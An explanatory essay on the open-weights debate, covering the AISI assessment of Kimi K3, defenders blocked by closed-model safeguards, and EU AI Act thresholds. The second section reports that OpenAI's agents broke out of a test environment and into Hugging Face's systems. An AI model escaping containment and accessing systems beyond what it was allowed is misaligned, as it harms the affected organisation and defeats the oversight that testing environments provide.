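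Anyone can look for faults in a model with published weights without needing permission, but by then their findings can no longer keep the model from people who would misuse it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerned a model that Moonshot launched on July 16 and planned to publish in full by July 27. Eleven days is very little time to find a dangerous ability, persuade a foreign company that it is serious and have the release stopped. AISI calls the risk of misuse after publication "persistent and irreversible".

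### The case for open weights and the case against

An incident in July 2026 gave supporters of open weights a good example. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then got help from GLM, Z.ai's open-weight model. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, uses the case to argue that closed models aren't inherently safer.

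A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so a filter meant for criminals will sometimes block their victims. People who defend hospitals or small software projects need a tool that works during an emergency and that no foreign company or government can switch off. Open weights also let researchers study models without asking the developer, and they make it harder for a few companies to keep the benefits of advanced AI to themselves, which was part of Bostrom's case for openness. Moonshot adds that open weights let more organisations check old software that nobody else looks at.

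Closed developers can partly answer this argument by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does with Mythos. That would have helped Hugging Face if it had already been approved. But it doesn't help defenders the company has never heard of, or those whose government is on bad terms with the United States.

Opponents of open weights reply that if a company discovers after release that its model can help somebody cause a disaster, it can quickly withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. Supporters often answer that a new release adds little risk because similar models are already available. That may be true of each release, but if several developers reason this way in turn, together they can make very dangerous abilities public without anyone having decided that this was wise.

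Openness is easier to defend when people can repair the damage, as with computer viruses, than when a single successful attack could kill a great many people. A developer can treat these two risks differently, since O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge about biological threats from models without making them worse at other subjects.

### Where the law draws the line

Governments have mostly hesitated to restrict open weights. In late July the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restrictions on open models. In October China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. The controls might affect Chinese open-weight models if officials treat publishing weights as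 exporting them.

Licences give developers little control over how others use published weights. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, @IT reports. If it doesn't, a developer may have trouble enforcing a ban on certain uses against someone who got the files from a third party.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. All these developers must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

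Developers of open-source models don't have to write this documentation. To qualify for the exemption, they must let anyone use, change and share the model, and publish its weights along with information about its design and use. They don't have to publish the training data, so the Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative does. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to pay. The licence for Alibaba's largest recent model restricts commercial use, and Kimi K3's licence is stricter than its predecessor's, so a model that people call open may not qualify under the Act.

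The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not its weights are public. (Protection against theft means little once anyone can download them.) The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

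operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²², which is less than one four-hundredth of the limit. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, so a model like it would reach the limit after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Developers of large open models have often reported training on between 15 and 36 trillion. A very capable open model could therefore stay just below the limit, although later stages of training add to the total.

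The Commission can close this gap by designating a smaller model based on its abilities, and a developer above the limit can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. Computing power is a sensible first test because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power. The limit also doesn't account for filtering of training data, so a model with extensive dangerous knowledge and one with none fall on the same side of it if they took the same computing power to train.

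People who modify a model are mostly outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. This threshold spares thousands of small companies that adapt open models for harmless purposes, but it also means the Act requires only the original developer to consider what happens when the safeguards are gone.

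Under the Act, the Commission, unlike AISI, can demand access to a closed model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. OpenAI could comply with such an order by switching the model off. If Moonshot received one for K3.1 Pro, it could take down its own files, but anyone who had already downloaded them could keep using and sharing them.
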